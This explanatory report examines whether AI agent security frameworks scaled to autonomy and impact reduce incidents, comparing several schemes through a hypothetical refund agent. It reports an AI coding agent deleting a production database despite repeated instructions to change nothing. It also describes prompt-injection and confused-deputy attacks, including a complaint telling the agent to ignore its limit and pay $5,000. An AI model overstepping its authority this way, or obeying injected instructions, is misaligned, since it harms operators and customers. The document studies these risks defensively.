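# Do AI security frameworks scaled to autonomy and impact reduce incidents?

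## What the frameworks are and what counts as an incident

An AI security framework is a written set of safeguards for organisations that build or run AI systems. Many recent ones concern AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools. A framework is risk-scaled if its safeguards get stricter as an agent acts more independently and could do more harm. Governments, industry bodies and companies have written such frameworks in the hope of reducing security incidents without burdening harmless systems.

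### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that answers customers' questions about returns. The first version can only look up orders and read the returns policy. It may give a customer bad advice or show one customer another's address. The second version can also prepare a refund, but an employee must approve it before any money moves. The third pays refunds of up to $200 on its own and passes larger ones to an employee. *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, an article in the trade publication CMSWire, describes the change as one from content risk, where the agent may answer wrongly, to operational risk, where it may do the wrong thing to an order.

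Between the first version and the second, the retailer widened the agent's scope of action, meaning what a system is able and permitted to do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls this "action-space" in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), while the software-security non-profit OWASP calls it "agency" in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. Between the second version and the third, the agent's autonomy rose, meaning how far a system decides and acts without human approval, but it gained no new tools. Scope and autonomy can rise separately, so a single scale from weak to powerful agents would hide the difference between them. IMDA gives the example of a coding agent that may search and read any file without asking but can't change any, and another that edits files and browses the web but needs approval at each step.

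Impact is how severe and widespread the harm would be if the system failed or someone misused it. For the refund agent, it depends on how much money the agent can send, whose records it can open and whether the retailer can get a payment back. IMDA lists scope of action, reversibility and access to sensitive data as factors in impact, and autonomy and task complexity as factors in likelihood, the chance that something goes wrong. This division is useful, but autonomy also affects the size of the harm, because an agent that pays refunds on its own can repeat one mistake across hundreds of orders before anyone checks.

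A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. The $200 limit, the employee's approval click and a log of every payment are all controls. Another is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. *When AI Agents Take Actions* (CX Today) describes a typical lapse, in which an agent only needs to read a customer's balance but has a credential that also lets it edit the balance.

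Approval steps take time, and people who must approve everything tend to stop reading what they approve. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, describes practitioners who must choose between letting an agent run to the end and reviewing each step. Risk-scaled frameworks offer a middle option by sorting systems into tiers, with the same controls required for every system in a tier. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests in this way. Its agent resets passwords without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval to correct the mappings between connected systems, and does not touch security settings.

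Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the AI system reads. For example, a customer might include in a complaint an instruction for the agent to disregard its limit and pay $5,000. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands apart from data, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, so it has no firm boundary between the retailer's instructions and the customer's. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness, and advises them to plan for the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do.

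For the read-only agent, that worst case is a leak of customer records. For the third version, it also includes theft of up to $200 at a time, if the payment software enforces the limit. If the limit is only written in the agent's instructions, an attacker can try to get the agent to exceed it. IMDA therefore recommends using system-level controls to enforce approval wherever possible.

### Who writes the frameworks and who must follow them

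In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, proposed six levels of autonomy for AI agents. The proposal follows existing schemes for cars and drones. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard, has six levels of driving automation, from none to full. Drone schemes require more certification and training as flights become more autonomous and the ground below more crowded. The retailer's three versions would sit at Level 0 (the system only informs), Level 1 (a person approves each action) and Level 3 (the system acts alone within set limits). Reavis added that autonomy does not determine risk by itself, since a Level 3 agent doing easily reversible work does not pose the same risk as one moving money. Reavis also estimates that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy, but this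 is a practitioner's impression based on conversations and unnamed surveys.

Most of these documents are not legally binding. Singapore's framework is voluntary, although Conventus Law, in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is also voluntary, but it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A retailer that followed this advice strictly would probably never build the third version of the refund agent.

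Voluntary guidance can become binding in several ways. A company can adopt it as internal policy, as Dayos did with its own tiers. Staff must then comply, though outsiders may never learn whether they do. A company can also seek certification. *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (Virtualization Review, 2026) describes CSA's STAR for AI programme, whose levels range from self-assessment to certification by an outside body against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate records that an auditor found the required processes in place, but it does not measure incidents.

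Law is different because companies must follow it. The EU's AI Act takes a risk-based approach, which Reavis considers close in spirit to autonomy levels, though the levels might not match the Act's categories neatly. Sector-specific rules cover a single industry, such as banking or medical devices, and that industry's regulator usually enforces them.

### What counts as an incident

In this report, a security incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, or in which the system leaks or damages data or acts beyond its authority. This definition includes events without an attacker. For example, in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a customer, during a code freeze, after the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Nobody had tampered with the agent, which had a credential for the live database and a task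 that seemed to call for a database change.

Cases like this are common among publicly reported agent failures. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of agent incidents and found 72 that had caused real-world harm. Of these, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 76 were prompt injection. A framework aimed mainly at attackers could therefore work as intended and still miss most of the harm in that collection. OWASP's account of the causes covers incidents with and without an attacker, because it attributes the damage to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, whatever the trigger.

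In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026), two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed separating attacks on AI from harm caused by AI's misuse or malfunction. An attack counts as an incident once it puts the system or its data in imminent jeopardy, while a malfunction counts only if it has caused harm. Their malfunction category also includes problems outside security, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions.

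Authority is the hardest part of the definition to apply. If the refund agent misreads $40 as $140 and pays it, it has made an error but stayed within its $200 limit. If the retailer then lowers the limit to $100 but doesn't have the payment software enforce it, the same mistake becomes an unauthorised payment, which the retailer logs as a security incident. A stricter framework can therefore raise the number of recorded incidents while the harm stays the same.

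Incident counts also depend on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, which monitors news reports of AI incidents, defines an incident as an event that caused actual harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. It classified *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), a forecast of trouble with company agents, as a hazard. Wang and colleagues count demonstrations on commercial products as incidents. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria for rebuilding, 72 had harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, so the definition alone changes the total almost threefold.

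The number of incidents, the incident rate and severity can each move in a different direction. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by some measure of use, such as tasks run or agents deployed. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 requests in January and 12 end in an incident, then handles 100,000 in June and 30 do. The number of incidents has more than doubled, but the rate has fallen from 12 per 10,000 requests to 3. Neither figure measures severity, which could have risen if one of the June incidents exposed every customer's address while all of January's were small overpayments. A claim that a framework "reduced incidents" means little unless the person making it specifies which of the three fell and what measure of use any rate is based on.

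### Three questions and the comparisons they need

An experimenter can test whether a control works by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it and measuring the difference in the rate of harm. This takes many runs because a model's choices vary from one to the next. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit deletion offline as a software project whose tests ran against the live database. They also made a copy whose tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs on the first version and in none of the 15 runs on the second, so keeping test data separate from live data worked as a control in that setting.

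Testing whether adopting a framework lowers incidents requires comparing incident rates at organisations that adopted it with rates at similar organisations that did not, ideally before and after the date of adoption, using one definition of an incident throughout. Laboratory proof that a control works is not enough, because a company may never switch the control on, or its employees may approve refunds without reading them. Reavis calls a policy confining an agent to development systems "meaningless" if the agent can reach production. Researchers therefore have to record what adopters did as well as what they signed.

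The claim that scaling controls works better than applying the same controls everywhere sets risk-scaled frameworks apart from ordinary good security, and it is the hardest of the three to test. Comparing adopters with organisations that do nothing cannot test it, because a risk-scaled framework might do better simply by adding controls. The fair comparison is with a uniform baseline that requires about the same resources. For example, the retailer could have employees spend 40 hours a week checking a random sample of all refunds, or spend those 40 hours on the large ones only, and compare the losses. Any advantage of the second arrangement would come from where the retailer put its effort.

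### Selection bias and confounding

Outside the laboratory, organisations choose whether to adopt a framework, and those that adopt one differ from the rest. This can cause selection bias, which distorts results when the organisations or incidents studied differ from others in ways that affect the outcome. If careful companies adopt the framework first, it will look effective even if it does nothing. If companies adopt it after a bad breach, or because they run the most dangerous agents, it may look useless or even harmful. A related problem is confounding, where a third factor influences both things being compared. For example, a large security team makes a company more likely to adopt a framework and, independently, less likely to suffer a breach.

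Incident records have the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example. It holds 487 public records of agent-related events. In the 336 where a generative AI system itself acted, the share involving real harm was 8% for both assistants and agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The records reached the public by different routes, so this pattern does not prove that approval steps prevent harm. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 came from researchers who had found or demonstrated a weakness, usually before it harmed anyone. More than half of those about fully autonomous agents came from attacks and failures in the field, which nearly always get noticed because they caused harm.

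Kumar and colleagues then recalculated the shares as if every autonomy group had the same mix of routes. They did so across the full registry, so the results are not strictly comparable with the first set, but the slope almost vanished: 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Autonomy may still be dangerous. The registry cannot settle it either way, since it contains no count of agents in use and, as its makers point out, people seldom report controls that held. (Their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them no obvious reason to play the danger down.)

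The legal force of a framework affects how well researchers can get around these problems. When guidance is voluntary, companies choose whether to adopt it, and researchers have to guess why. When a law applies to some companies earlier than others, or only to those above a certain size, which companies are covered depends partly on factors unrelated to how careful they are. If a law binds every company on the same day, researchers have no exempt companies to use as a comparison.

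## How controls are tied to autonomy and impact

Risk-scaled frameworks rate an agent and set the controls each rating requires. The main frameworks require mostly the same controls, including access limits, approval steps, logs and a way to shut the agent down, but they base their ratings on different things. Some use how freely the agent acts, others combine several factors into a score, and the EU's AI Act relies mainly on what the system is for. As a result, one framework can treat an agent as routine while another advises companies not to build it.

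### Levels of autonomy

In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Reavis proposed six levels that rate only how independently an agent acts, and a company has to enforce them by other means. Reavis estimates that most organisations using agents set autonomy case by case and have no technical means of enforcing the limits they choose. If that is right, many agents that are officially at Level 1 actually operate at Level 3.

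Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has four tiers, which it calls "scopes" (a different use of the word from "scope of action"). *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* explains them with an agent that arranges meetings. At Scope 1, a person asks the agent when two colleagues are free. The agent can read their calendars but not change them, so the person books the meeting. At Scope 2, the agent can send the invitation once the person approves it. At Scope 3, the person asks for a meeting, and the agent picks a time and books it without further approval. At Scope 4, agents act without a request from a person. In the example, one agent summarises a video call, and a second finds in the summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday and books the session.

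AWS then lists controls for each scope under six headings. The table below gives examples from three of them.

| Scope | Identity | Logging | Control of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reads only | User and service log in, with read-only access | Local activity logs | Checks on inputs and outputs |
| 2: acts after approval | Approvers must also prove who they are | Records of recommendations and of people's decisions | Nothing passes without approval |
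| 3: acts alone on request | The agent has its own identity and delegated authority | Every action, with the reasoning behind it | Tools run in a sandbox, cut off from other systems |
| 4: starts work itself | Continuous identity checks | Continuous logging, searched for patterns | Anomaly detection and automatic containment |

From one scope to the next, AWS replaces or loosens some controls as well as adding others. Between Scopes 2 and 3, it stops requiring a person to approve each change and relies instead on sandboxes, fuller logs and monitoring. Experiments would have to test whether these prevent as much harm as the approval step did, and the answer may well differ between booking meetings and paying refunds. The limits on what an agent may do also loosen in one respect, from boundaries fixed in advance at Scope 1 to boundaries that adjust themselves at Scope 4. A companion page, *Agentic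 AI Security Scoping Matrix*, adds that a Scope 4 agent must still never act outside its designed purpose.

The post is also inconsistent about where some controls belong. Its table first lists anomaly detection at Scope 4, which covers the most independent agents, but its practical advice includes monitoring with anomaly detection at Scope 1, which covers the simplest.

In a later post for public-sector customers, AWS says many organisations need the most clarity on the boundary between Scopes 2 and 3. A Scope 2 agent proposes each action and waits for approval. A Scope 3 agent acts within set boundaries and hands a case to a person when the case exceeds its authority or its confidence is too low. It should then report what it tried, why it is unsure and which options it recommends, so that the person doesn't have to investigate from scratch. The authority limit is the more dependable trigger,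 because payment software can enforce a $200 limit whatever the agent concludes, while a confidence threshold only helps if the agent recognises its own mistakes.

AWS recommends using permissions to limit an agent's scope of action and oversight to limit its autonomy, but scope of action and autonomy rise together in the matrix, from none to limited to high to full. An agent that has access to a company's whole finance system but needs approval for every action would fall in Scope 2, alongside one that can only send calendar invitations. An agent that can read any file it chooses but change none doesn't fit neatly in Scope 1, which is read-only but assumes fixed steps, or in Scope 2, which allows free reading but assumes that the agent can also make changes.

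The matrix barely accounts for impact. The meeting agent that books without asking and the retailer's agent that pays refunds of up to $200 are both at Scope 3. AWS recommends stronger protection for an agent's stored memory as its data becomes more sensitive, but this sensitivity doesn't change the scope. A company that wants its controls to reflect the size of the possible harm has to make that judgement itself.

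### A score that includes impact

In November 2025, CSA published a scheme that puts impact into the rating. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced it as the work of a council of chief information security officers, the executives who would have to use it. In *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), the association starts from the worst that could happen if the system made a mistake or someone misused it, and calculates:

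**System risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact**

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. Permissions, which are close to scope of action, are what the system can read, change, run or delegate. Impact is the most harm one bad event could plausibly do, given the permissions and autonomy the company has granted. The paper describes what low and high scores mean for each factor, and what a medium score means for every factor except impact.

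| Factor | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A convenience | Affects customers or routine decisions, with a fallback | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
| Autonomy | Recommends, and a person acts | Takes bounded actions under approvals, rate limits or policies | Chains tools together, starts jobs or other agents, adapts over time |
| Permissions | Reads a narrow set of harmless data | Makes targeted changes or reads sensitive data | Changes live systems or policies, or acts as other users |
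| Impact | Contained and easy to undo | Between the two | Spreads fast and is hard to undo |

The rating has no separate factor for likelihood. The reasoning is that threats change, while the consequences of a failure stay much the same and so are a steadier basis for a rating. Autonomy is included because a mistake can go further when no person is there to stop it.

The paper's arithmetic has errors. The text calls for a five-point scale, but the scoring table runs from 1 to 3, which gives totals from 1 to 81. Its example of a high-risk system, an agent that can change access policies in live systems, scores 3, 2, 3 and 3. These multiply to 54, but the paper prints 48. The same figure appears in *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview the association published two weeks earlier. No four scores from the table multiply to 48, so the figure may be left over from a draft with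 a longer scale. The agent is dangerous on either total, but a company that uses the example to check its own scoring will not get the printed total.

Two employees could both follow the written guidance and still give the same refund agent very different scores. One might score the third version, which pays up to $200 on its own, 2 on everything because it affects customers, acts within a policy, makes targeted changes and can lose only small amounts of money. The total would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A colleague might notice that the paper advises a higher criticality score for systems that control payments, and that paying a refund changes a live system. The colleague's total would be 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36, more than double the first.

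If the retailer requires an employee to approve every refund, the colleague could lower autonomy from 2 to 1, which would halve the score to 18. But the description of a medium score already covers bounded actions under approvals, so a strict assessor could keep autonomy at 2 and the total at 36. The retailer would have a better case for the lower autonomy score if it also took away the agent's payment credential and sent each refund from the employee's own account. The agent would then only recommend refunds, and its permissions score would also drop to 2, for a total of 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 12. This stronger approval step lowers the score further, and a manipulated agent can't get around it because it has no means of paying anyone.

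A company needs cut-offs to turn a score into a tier, but the paper provides none and describes low, medium and high risk only in words. If the retailer starts its high tier at 25, the colleague's score of 36 is high, and an approval step that lowers it to 18 moves the agent to medium. If the high tier starts at 40, the agent is medium with or without the approval step, so the step doesn't change which controls it needs. The paper's example supports the higher cut-off. It puts an online shop's support chatbot that issues refunds by preset rules in the medium tier, because the company could absorb and correct the losses. Multiplying such ratings also has mathematical problems, since a 2 need not mean twice the risk of a 1.

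The tier then determines how much of the association's AI Controls Matrix a company applies. The matrix lists more than 240 control objectives in 18 areas. A low-risk system needs a governance policy, data protection, restrictions on who can use or alter it, and basic testing. Management might review it from time to time instead of commissioning a formal audit. A medium-risk system also needs tests against deliberate attacks, control over model updates, proper logs and a plan for AI incidents, as well as bias audits if it makes decisions about people. A high-risk system needs nearly everything in the matrix, including an independent audit at least once a year, a shutdown mechanism and a way for people to take over.

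The paper describes a hypothetical financial firm that controls its trading agent more strictly than its customer chatbot. The trading agent could lose millions in seconds, so the firm tests it on unusual market conditions, logs every decision, halts it automatically at set thresholds and perhaps requires a person to sign off on trades above a certain size. The chatbot gets privacy safeguards, content filters and logs, but the firm skips the outside audit and the backup systems during the pilot. The core argument for risk-scaled frameworks is that money saved on a system like the chatbot can pay for work on one like the trading agent, where a failure would cost far more.

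The paper is much vaguer about which controls go with which tier. It suggests that a company might justify a medium rating to a regulator by reporting that it had applied 150 of the controls, but it doesn't list the 150. Two companies could therefore follow the scheme at the medium tier and have quite different protections, which would make a study of adopters hard to interpret. The evidence for the scheme is also thin. None of the paper's eight listed sources is a study of whether tiered controls lower incident rates, and they include a LinkedIn post, a Medium article and a Wikipedia entry on a fatal self-driving car crash.

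The method is also partly circular. The paper tells assessors to lower the autonomy score when a company enforces guardrails such as approvals, tightly limited tools and automatic cut-offs, and the lower score can then put the system in a tier that demands fewer controls. This works only while those guardrails stay in place. If the retailer's approval step lowers its agent to medium, and a manager later suspends approvals during the Christmas rush, the agent is running at a higher risk than its controls were chosen for. The Cloud Security Alliance partly guards against this by calling for a new score at purchase, at renewal and after any material change. It also asks suppliers to export records proving that the controls are in use, and companies to keep all four scores as well as the total, because two systems with the same total can be dangerous for different reasons.

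### Singapore's factors and the Dayos tiers

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which IMDA published in May 2026, lists risk factors but has no formula for weighing them, so companies judge how much each one matters. Besides those already described, the impact factors include how much error the business area tolerates and whether the agent can reach outside systems. The likelihood factors include the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to outside systems, its supplier and the complexity of the whole system. IMDA added the last two in this version, after feedback from more than 60 companies. An agent run by a supplier is riskier if the company can't see how it works, and several agents that hand work to each other can fail in ways that testing each one alone would not reveal.

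Access to outside systems appears on both lists. The refund agent's connection to a payment provider lets it do harm by sending money that is hard to get back. The agent is also open to attack through customers' messages, any of which could contain a prompt injection. Limiting the size of refunds reduces the harm but leaves the agent just as easy to manipulate, while filtering messages makes it harder to manipulate but doesn't limit the harm if an attack succeeds. IMDA recommends finding such weak points by taint tracing, which means mapping every route that untrusted material can take through the system. For the retailer, the route to watch runs from the text of a complaint, through the agent, to the payment tool.

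IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. In the first, a person reviews every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and in the third, only at critical ones such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, a person may audit the agent's work afterwards. Companies can monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, to catch those who approve without reading. IMDA also points out that some tasks don't need an agent, because ordinary software following fixed rules would do them more predictably.

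Dayos, the automation company from the earlier IT-request example, built tiers from a similar list. It used Hero, an agent platform it sells, to replace its own copy of ServiceNow, a widely used system for handling IT requests. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

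About 60% of requests fell into Tier 1, which covers password resets, access requests and status questions. The agent proposes a solution, the employee accepts it or objects, and the agent adjusts it until the request is closed. No engineer takes part, but the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer checks a sample in biweekly audits. Tier 2, with 30% of requests, includes broken connections between systems and changes to the list of accounts in the company's books. Here the agent searches logs, identifies the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it takes effect. The remaining 10%, in Tier 3, are software releases, security changes and permission changes. The agent doesn't work on these, although Dayos plans to reconsider some of them as safeguards improve.

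These tiers apply to kinds of action, whereas the AWS scopes and the CSA score apply to whole systems. The same agent handles one request alone, waits for approval on the next and leaves a third to people. When a whole system gets a single rating, one dangerous ability can lead to heavy controls on everything else the agent does, or an assessor can overlook that ability among many harmless tasks. Rating actions separately avoids this problem but requires software that sorts requests correctly. Here the agent itself sorts them by urgency and complexity, so a misleading request might end up in a lower tier than it should.

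The reversibility test also misses damage that remains after an action is undone. Dayos reasons that Tier 1 mistakes cause no lasting damage because every action there can be undone. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can lock the account again and may never recover the files the impostor copied in the meantime. The employee's confirmation doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the one confirming. Access requests are also hard to classify, because granting one changes what somebody is permitted to see, which looks a lot like the permission changes in Tier 3.

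Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no figures, before or after the change, for incidents such as wrongly closed requests, unauthorised access or reversed actions. The savings came from cancelling software, so Dayos would have made them even if the new agent had caused more incidents than the old system. The case shows that a company can run a tiered scheme at modest cost. To show whether the scheme reduced incidents, Dayos would have to publish its audit results alongside the error rate of the engineers who used to handle the same requests.

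### Limits on use

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also encourage companies to ask whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task before giving it to an agent. Under this guidance, a company keeps agents away from riskier tasks instead of adding controls until the risk is acceptable.

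The agencies' hypothetical scenarios explain some of this caution. In one, a company uses an agent to sort support requests and look up customers' accounts. The company connects an outside scheduling tool without properly reviewing its privileges, and checks permissions only when the system starts. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the old permissions to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The support agent would have earned a fairly low rating by itself. The danger came from its connections, which an assessor who rates agents one by one could easily miss.

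In a second scenario, an agent's rating goes out of date. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents begin to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. Specialists call this a confused deputy, a system with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. The regular re-scoring that CSA recommends might catch the growing dependence on the agent, but only if the assessor also looks at the other agents.

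The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks doesn't match how organisations already use them. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support essential work. For organisations already past the low-risk limit, the part of the guidance that remains useful is its controls: least privilege, separation between agents, and permission checks at every request.

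The EU's AI Act ties its requirements mainly to a system's purpose. It bans some uses, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency for certain others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. High-risk uses include medical devices, credit scoring, employment decisions and the control of critical infrastructure, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes. Autonomy plays a smaller part. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only does narrow or preparatory work, unless it profiles people. Connecting a low-risk chatbot to more tools doesn't by itself move it to a higher category, even if it could then do much more damage.

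CSA presents its scheme as close in philosophy to the Act, but the two classify one of CSA's own examples differently. CSA puts software that screens job applicants' CVs in the medium tier because staff can review the recommended rejections and correct unfair ones. Under the Act, a system's use in recruitment makes it high-risk, which triggers a set of duties that includes human oversight. The Act's approach makes it harder for a company to get a lower rating by promising a review that busy staff may not carry out.

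The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. Industry-specific rules, such as those for medical devices, can apply on top of the Act.

### The refund agent under each scheme

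The table below applies the schemes to all three versions of the retailer's agent. The CSA scores are examples of what reasonable assessors might give, and the Dayos row applies that company's tests to a kind of work it doesn't cover.

| Scheme | Looks up orders | Prepares refunds for approval | Pays up to $200 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance autonomy levels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 |
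| AWS scopes | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Cloud Security Alliance risk score | 8 | 8 to 36 | 16 to 36 |
| Dayos tiers, from IMDA | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Probably not allowed |
| Australian Signals Directorate advice | Doubtful, since it reads customers' addresses | Doubtful | Advises against |
| EU AI Act | Customers must know it is an AI | The same | The same |

The first two rows agree because both depend on the approval step. The risk score may not distinguish the second version from the third, because its description of medium autonomy covers both approvals and spending limits. Under the Dayos tests, a small refund is not very harmful but is only partly reversible, because a customer may refuse to send the money back. That would put it in Tier 2, where a person has to approve, so the retailer would go back to the second version. The EU's requirement stays the same across the row, although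 the agent goes from answering questions to spending money.

The two schemes that agreed on the third version would disagree after a small change to it. Suppose the agent pays the refund as soon as the warehouse scans a returned parcel, instead of waiting for a customer to write in. The tools, the $200 limit and the money at stake stay the same. Reavis's scale would keep the agent at Level 3, because it still acts alone within set limits. AWS would move it to Scope 4, because nobody now makes a request, and would recommend continuous identity checks and automatic containment. Yet the new version may be safer, because a parcel scan is much harder to fake than a complaint and the agent no longer has to read anything a customer has written before it pays.

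## Theoretical reasons to expect success or failure

Rating agents takes time that a company could have spent protecting them. Whether the ratings are worth that time depends mostly on how much the possible losses vary between agents and on whether the ratings are accurate.

### Putting protection where losses are largest

The case for scaling starts from the fact that reviewers and money are scarce. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled how a company should spend a security budget. In their model:

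**Expected loss = threat × vulnerability × loss**

Threat is the probability that someone attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and loss is the cost of a successful attack. Each extra dollar of security prevents less loss than the one before, so a company should stop spending when the next dollar would reduce expected loss by less than a dollar. Other things being equal, it should spend more where the potential loss is larger.

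Suppose that in a week the retailer's agent pays 9,000 refunds of $20 and 1,000 refunds of $200, and that 1% of each kind are wrong. The errors add up to $3,800. An employee can check 1,000 refunds in 40 hours and spots every error among them. Checking a random tenth of all refunds would prevent about $380 of losses, while spending the same 40 hours on only the $200 refunds would prevent $2,000, more than five times as much.

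The model also implies that a company may do better to spend on protecting moderately vulnerable information than the most vulnerable information, which may cost too much to protect. Prompt injection may make some agents too expensive to protect, since even expensive filters may not reliably stop it.

The retailer can instead reduce the loss with a spending limit in the payment software, which it can set without knowing how likely an attack is. The limit has to cover total spending, for example $5,000 a day, because an agent limited only to $200 per payment can still lose $100,000 in 500 payments. This is a strong argument for least privilege, but a company can apply least privilege to every agent without sorting them into tiers.

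Many specialists share this preference for limits. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. The leaders ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among possible security projects. They ranked a risk-management framework for agents fourth for cost-effectiveness and tenth for importance. These rankings are opinions about what to build, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

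Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses, because a company facing ruin would pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. This strengthens the case for protecting the most dangerous agents heavily, but a company can't use their formula to calculate how much to spend on that protection.

### The case for a uniform baseline

A uniform baseline avoids scoring errors because nobody has to score systems for autonomy and impact. It also leaves no lightly protected tier for attackers to start from, unlike in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario about a support agent, where the attacker started from one.

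The best theoretical support for a compulsory minimum comes from a simulation in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) of 5,000 organisations facing 50 ransomware groups. The organisations ended up better off overall when all of them had to spend at least 2% of their resources on security each round than when each spent whatever amount was best for itself. Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that the organisations' main problem was poor coordination, not poor decisions.

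The result may not carry over to agents inside one company, where a single security team can coordinate everything. It also compares a minimum with free choice, so it doesn't show that controls above the minimum should be uniform.

Diminishing returns can favor either scaling or the baseline, depending on how much damage an attack on each agent could do. On the curve that Hastings and Sethumadhavan assume, spending 1% of resources on security stops 28 of every 100 attacks, while going from 4% to 5% stops only about 8 more. If agents followed the same curve, the same money would stop three and a half times as many attacks on an unprotected agent as on a well-protected one. It should still go to the well-protected agent if a successful attack there would cost more than three and a half times as much. Scaling therefore makes sense for a bank that runs both a trading agent and an agent that books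 meetings, because an attack on the first could easily cost thousands of times as much. For two agents with similar access, the baseline is probably the better use of the money.

The Cloud Security Alliance argues that a single checklist may under-protect high-stakes systems or over-burden low-stakes ones, but its own scheme still requires basic security for every system. The practical disagreement is therefore about how high to set that minimum, since money spent on raising it can't be spent on securing the most dangerous agents.

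### What a risk score can hide

Scaling security controls to autonomy and impact helps only if the ratings put agents in roughly the right order. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the tables that many organisations use to turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Typical tables can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, using a table can be worse than guessing at random.

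A table that rates frequency and severity as high or low can rank hazards in the wrong order when the more frequent hazards are less severe. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two figures for any hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has one high rating, so the table puts it in the medium category, but its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 has no high rating and goes in the low category, but its risk is 0.14, more than twice as much. Agents may well fit this pattern, making small errors every day and deleting a database once in several years.

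Multiplying ratings can hide even larger differences. The Cloud Security Alliance cites IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, as a precedent for its own approach. A draft of IEC 62443 multiplied a likelihood rating from 1 to 5 by an impact rating from 1 to 5. Braband (2016), who works for Siemens, criticised this method in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, asking what B × C would mean if the ratings were letters and pointing out that in such schemes, risks with the same product can differ by a factor of almost 1,000.

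The same can happen with the alliance's score. Suppose an impact rating of 1 means a loss of $1,000 and a rating of 3 means a loss of $10 million. Agent A has an autonomy rating of 3 and an impact rating of 1, and it fails ten times a year. Agent B has an autonomy rating of 1 and an impact rating of 3, and it fails once a year. If their other ratings match, they get the same score, although the yearly losses are $10,000 for A and $10 million for B.

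Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them is no more correct in principle. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that there is no correct way to combine ratings that only give an order. If the company adds the ratings, an agent rated 3, 3, 1 and 1 ties with one rated 2, 2, 2 and 2, at 8 each. If it multiplies them, the first agent scores 9 and the second scores 16.

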